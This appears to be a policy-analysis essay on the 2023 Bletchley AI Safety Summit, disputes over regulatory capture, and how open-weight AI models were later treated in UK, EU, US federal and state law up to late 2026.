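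Most of the diplomacy happened before the summit. Clifford told MPs that he and his colleagues had been in touch with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly, then daily, and had spent a lot of time with the Commission.

Officials may have missed the deadline, as they often do, and no public record shows that they met it. A copy of the final text from 25 October would settle this. Even if they met the deadline, they had time to take account of the objections, because the public argument had started well before it. LeCun's interview with the Financial Times appeared while governments had the draft, and investors had been complaining about regulatory capture since the summer.

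The quarrel of 29 October and Mozilla's letter probably had little effect on the Declaration because they came too late. If officials had already left open models out by 16 October, the more likely reasons are the need for general language and the focus on capabilities. The UK's reluctance to regulate probably also contributed. The claim that open-weight supporters defeated a restriction has the least evidence.

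### Failing to change the framing, and the claim that closed labs wrote it

Critics of the Declaration often conflated the claim that Meta and its allies failed to change the summit's focus on frontier risk with the claim that OpenAI and other closed labs wrote that focus into the text.

There is good evidence that Meta failed to move the Declaration away from frontier risk. The UK announced the frontier scope in September, used it in the October draft and kept it in the Declaration. Like LeCun, Vice-President Kamala Harris wanted a different emphasis. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, she discussed harms that were already happening and asked whether losing his healthcare because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him" in the case of one old man, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The United States did not change the Declaration's focus either, whether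 or not it could have, so Meta's failure is not surprising.

Much less evidence supports the claim about the closed labs. Lewis Liu, who ran a British AI company called Eigen Technologies, said the Declaration's language about catastrophe reflected an agenda set by big technology companies. In City AM's *AI*, he called OpenAI and its peers some of the most influential lobbyists before the summit and said start-ups feared these companies could stifle open-source AI. IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit*, a commentary from a French foreign-policy think tank, made a similar charge about the agenda and argued that the large companies wanted licensing to slow down open-source rivals.

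But the Declaration doesn't mention licensing, which OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly asked for that year. It was their best-known request, so they would probably have included it if they had written the text. The officials also toned down the draft's language on danger, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to frighten governments on the labs' behalf.

The labs may still have influenced the text indirectly by helping to popularise the term "frontier AI". Showing that they wrote the framing would require a company's draft, email or comments containing language that later appeared in the Declaration.

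Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture when he spoke to the committee. He said the summit had put the burden on a few very large companies and spared small ones, because anyone who builds something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. This is a fair defence of the testing agreement, but it does not address who influenced the agenda. He also assumed that small firms would not build their own models, since these cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The start-up Mistral AI had just built a model, though it was much less powerful than those he was describing.

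The UK has not published the drafts, the comments from other governments or what companies told officials about the text. Without these, nobody can say who softened the passage on control, whether any country proposed a sentence about open models, or whether France or China would have refused to sign a text that included one. For the same reason, it would be wrong to conclude either that a lab succeeded in shaping the Declaration or that none tried.

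### Where the dispute left a trace

The argument over open models is much easier to find in the discussions around the Declaration than in its text. Several people at the summit told Reuters that the risks of open-source AI came up repeatedly in private, according to the New Straits Times. Politico's sources said the same.

OpenUK's *AI Action Summit AI Openness Report* repeats a story that people at Bletchley said "open source" just twice. This can't be right, given these accounts and the UK's own notes. The story may have started because the subject came up so rarely in the public speeches.

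Participants disagreed about which side the discussions favored. Hall heard no consensus, while CSIS described a "general skepticism" of open models that seemed aimed almost entirely at Llama 2. The CSIS account closely follows the UK's published notes on Yi's roundtable, which record the most concern about open release, so it may reflect that session more than the whole event.

The Declaration was already finished, but these conversations could still affect what the UK published next. On the first morning, Michelle Donelan told delegates that their discussions would "set the tone of the Chair's summary" (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). The next day's summary included an item on the debate over open-source models.

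The critics alone do not explain that item. The UK had already covered open release in its October discussion paper, and people who feared misuse had their own reasons to bring it up. The request in the notes to discuss the subject "not too heatedly" is a better sign of the public quarrel, because it is about how people were arguing.

The UK's choice of guests is the most concrete sign that it wanted to hear from open developers. Clifford said the organisers began with seven companies that had made safety commitments to the White House, then added Mistral AI and Elon Musk's company to the second day's list. He called Mistral AI's focus on open source crucial and described it as "an important voice to have at the table". He did not say whether the critics' complaints had prompted the invitation.

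He also told the committee that governments needed to test the full model if a developer was going to release it openly, since anyone would be able to do anything with it. With a chatbot, he said, they could test what the public would see. The companies' written agreement doesn't make this distinction, so the organisers had thought about open weights in more detail than their joint texts suggest.

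Sunak used Dowden's phrase after the summit, committing to "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source", according to Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*.

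## Did licensing or limits on open models follow?

Critics in 2023 expected governments to start requiring permission for powerful models, and thought the people who publish weights would suffer most. By December 2026, none of the UK, the European Union or the United States had passed such a law. The US government did force Anthropic to take its best models offline in 2026, but Anthropic had kept the weights of those models private.

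| Jurisdiction | Permission needed before release? | Limit on publishing weights? | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | No | No law on frontier models |
| European Union | No, though regulators can order a withdrawal | No general limit | Less paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" |
| United States (federal) | No general rule; one order against a closed developer in June 2026 | No | Official advice in 2024 against restrictions for the time being |
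| California | No | No | Same duties as closed models, for very large models only |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | Same duties as closed models, for the largest developers only |

China, which also joined the Declaration, has required many public AI services to undergo security assessments and register since August 2023, before the summit. Those rules apply to services rather than weights. Chinese laboratories have since become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

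### Britain's debate about capture

Three months after the summit, a UK House of Lords committee took up the critics' complaint, concluding in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing".

They used the term "capture" more broadly than Wei and colleagues. In their view, capture could be unintentional, and could come from lobbying, groupthink, or officials who knew too little about the technology and relied on a small circle of industry experts. They wanted the government to measure how new standards affect competition, consult the public on technical standards before adopting them, and let outsiders challenge its policies.

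The evidence behind this conclusion was fairly thin. Much of it came from interested parties, such as OpenUK and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned of a "government-protected cartel". The members did not identify a British rule that companies had skewed in their favour. They also examined Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies whom the government had put in charge of its Frontier AI Taskforce. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments and the government's turn towards safety in 2023, but they asked for more openness about how such appointees handle conflicts of interest.

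The members declined to take a side on open models. Microsoft and Google told them that they generally supported open technology very strongly but that powerful, openly available models needed more guardrails. Ben Brooks of Stability AI answered that past inaction on competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The members recommended making competition an explicit policy goal and ensuring that regulation did not stifle "low-risk" open developers, which would still let the government restrict a dangerous open model. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, took a similar view, telling the members that he would be very much in favour of open models if they could stay as they were, but that he worried about what the next generation would help malicious people do.

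Four days after the Lords reported, the government published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper. The government expected every country to need binding rules eventually, but not until people understood the risks better. In May 2024 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, criticised ministers for doing too little to protect competition and guard against regulatory capture, Computer Weekly reported.

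The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. Britain therefore has neither the licences critics feared nor the protections against regulatory capture the Lords wanted.

### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its rules. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on the models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

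The exemption does not apply to a model that poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The developer does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer cannot fully comply once the weights are public.

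Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well above the European threshold but below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have generally used. Meta would have had trouble claiming the exemption anyway, because the Commission stated in its 2025 guidelines that a licence with limits on the number of users does not count as free and open-source. The revenue limit in Muse Spark Open's licence would probably disqualify it too. The exemption is more useful to a group like EleutherAI, which uses standard licences and trains much smaller models.

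In July 2023, before Bletchley, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others published joint proposals asking for favourable treatment of open-source AI in the EU AI Act. In November, after the summit, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the planned rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha were lobbying for similar changes. The deal that negotiators reached that December kept binding rules but included an exemption for open models.

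This is the clearest case of open developers getting something they lobbied for. Bletchley had little to do with it, since the Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in 2021 and most of the argument over open source was about the Act's wording. Open developers also disagreed about the result. When the Commission produced a voluntary code in 2025 for complying with these duties, Mistral AI signed it and Meta refused.

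### Washington's reports and export orders

President Biden's executive order, which set the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, came before the summit, so Bletchley cannot have caused it. In the same order, Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights.

Nearly 50 organisations and academics sent the department a joint letter in March 2024. According to Mozilla (2024), they wanted officials to compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones, focus on how people use AI, and consult more than the national security agencies. Mozilla itself wrote that companies citing misuse as a reason for secrecy had "a clear agenda to stifle competition", but it offered no evidence about their motives.

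The recommendations in the department's July 2024 report were close to the requests in the letter. Officials used the marginal-risk test and advised against restricting open weights at that time. They thought the evidence was too weak either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently, so they recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The letter was one of more than 300 submissions, so its influence is hard to judge.

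President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that would have required an export licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to many countries. The rule exempted models whose weights were already published. Trump's officials dropped it in May.

In June 2026 they returned to export controls. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Officials cited a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

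Open-weight developers would find that standard even harder to meet, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. But an order like this would do little about a model that people had already copied. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still help after a model's publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

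The order also gave supporters of openness a new argument. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that businesses and governments were hurrying to obtain AI that nobody else could switch off.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closer to what the critics feared than anything in Washington. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut a model down, and they could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing a licence, but the state could have sued them afterwards.

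On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that they supported the bill's aims and its plan for a public computing service, CalCompute (Mozilla, 2024). But they objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" about harm, even from versions that other people had altered. They compared this to expecting the maker of a word processor to promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it.

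The point about altered versions is strong, because the original developer can't control them. The comparison to a word processor is weaker, because a word processor helps a kidnapper little more than a pencil would, while the bill dealt with models that might greatly increase what an attacker could do.

None of the three organisations was likely to spend $100 million on training a model. The greater risk for them was that larger companies, such as Meta, might stop publishing models. Even Llama 3.1 was below SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have affected the open models people were already using, though it might have affected the next ones.

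A week after the letter, Wiener softened the standard to "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed agency. The three organisations had thought the agency would have too much freedom to decide which models the law covered. Mozilla remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The open-source campaign may have made a veto easier, but Newsom's objection was a reason to cover more developers.

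The companies' positions did not fit LeCun's theory of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill along with Meta, while Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. But fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, which this bill did not require.

### Laws for the largest developers

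California tried again and passed SB 53 in September 2025. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also created a body to plan CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that the three open-source organisations had praised.

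New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with similar size thresholds. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that drops that ban and is much closer to California's law.

Neither state's law exempts open models, but almost all open developers are too small to be covered. The companies promised in 2023 to secure their weights, and writing that promise into law could have accidentally banned open release. California's drafters avoided this in SB 53 by requiring large developers to explain how they secure their *unreleased* weights.

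CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. This counts against the theory that large companies would use fear to obtain harsh rules. It fits better with the worry among experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, who mostly expected industry influence to produce weak rules.

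### What the closed labs asked for in 2026

The idea of requiring developers to get permission returned in the summer of 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published plans for regulating frontier models. The plans differ most in who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Models or developers covered | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | The most capable frontier models | Nobody; a federal centre would test them and recommend changes |
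| Anthropic, June | Developers using over 10²⁵ operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | An agency or a court, under several options |
| Demis Hassabis, July | Models that reach set scores on benchmarks | A standards body, once its tests had proved reliable |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn | As in its June plan | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department |

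OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would be the easiest for an open developer to accept. The government would have to finish its tests by a deadline, and the developer could go ahead if the government was late. OpenAI, like California, would require companies to protect only unreleased weights. It also wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier models without a recognised evaluation. A Chinese laboratory that published its weights without American testing would lose those agencies as customers, though anyone else could still download the model.

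Altman separately proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times. As Axios described it, the forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This would put little pressure on a country content to run downloaded models.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) asked that equally capable models face the same standards. An open model could still fail where an equally capable closed one passed, because the evaluator would judge each model's risk as deployed, with its safeguards. People who fear misuse will think this result is right, while LeCun would probably call it a ban on the best open models.

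Under the framework, an agency might also require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the developer could not do if it had published the weights. Anthropic raised licensing only for the independent evaluators, not for the models.

Hassabis's proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* came closest to licensing. Companies would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass tests before deployment in the United States. He wrote that the system could cover both open and closed models, but he exempted those below the frontier and wanted open-source representatives on the board of the proposed oversight body.

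The effect on open models would depend largely on how that body set its benchmarks, which Hassabis wanted it to update as AI improved. If the scores that triggered testing rose with the best closed models, an open model a few months behind might never need a test, even if it could do everything that had worried the testers a year earlier. The leading open developers would soon have to pass the tests if those scores stayed fixed.

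By November, Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable danger, in the near future, of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This narrow power to stop a release would not require developers to seek permission.

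### The capture charge returns

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, alarmed Washington by coming close to the best American models at a much lower price. Officials considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories they accused of "distillation", or training a model on the output of someone else's. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suggested that extra scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture.

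On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. They included Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credited Microsoft, which had asked for licences in 2023, with organising the letter. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and the list had 235 names by early August. Mark Zuckerberg separately called for lower barriers to open models that month.

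Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on its website that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because criminals and terrorists would ignore the ban. He wrote that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

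He rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine programme would take years. He thought testing should settle the question.

Anthropic argued against the ban that would hurt open competitors most, so it probably wasn't only trying to get rid of them. But Amodei's tests could still keep the strongest open models off the market, and Anthropic would gain if they did. Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He also argued that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, since people still need computing power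 to train and run them.

### Unfinished business in Congress

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The White House was also reviewing a plan for a standards body like the one Hassabis had proposed, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

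Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. The reported changes concern incident reports, disclosure and audits, not the publication of weights. On 18 November, California's government recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

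Licensing of weights is still plausible enough that lawyers are discussing its limits. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any such system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute proposed that laboratories wanting protection from antitrust law in order to cooperate on security should have to release open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.

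### How the predictions have done

LeCun's warning that governments might regulate open-source AI out of existence has not come true. Europe gave open developers an exemption, American states wrote laws that cover few of them because most are too small, and Meta published its largest open model yet in October 2026. It is still unclear whether a small number of companies will control AI, as he also feared. If they do, the cost of computing power may be a likelier cause than any law passed so far.

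Ng's prediction that licensing would crush innovation is untested because no Western government adopted licensing. He and Mozilla were right that people would keep proposing strict controls in the name of safety. SB 1047 threatened large open releases, and the final stage of Hassabis's proposal would effectively be licensing.

They were less right about who would benefit. The laws that passed imposed their costs on the largest developers, including the closed labs. The federal government's harshest action was to shut down a closed model, and the push to restrict Chinese open models had as much to do with trade and rivalry with China as with fear of extinction.

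The United States has not created the licensing agency that Altman described to the Senate in 2023. The European Union, California and New York have turned some of the voluntary promises into legal duties, as some people at Bletchley expected. But the European rules were well under way before the summit, and the two states drew on the thresholds in Biden's order and on their own fights over earlier bills. Nothing in the public record of those laws shows that they would have been different without Bletchley.
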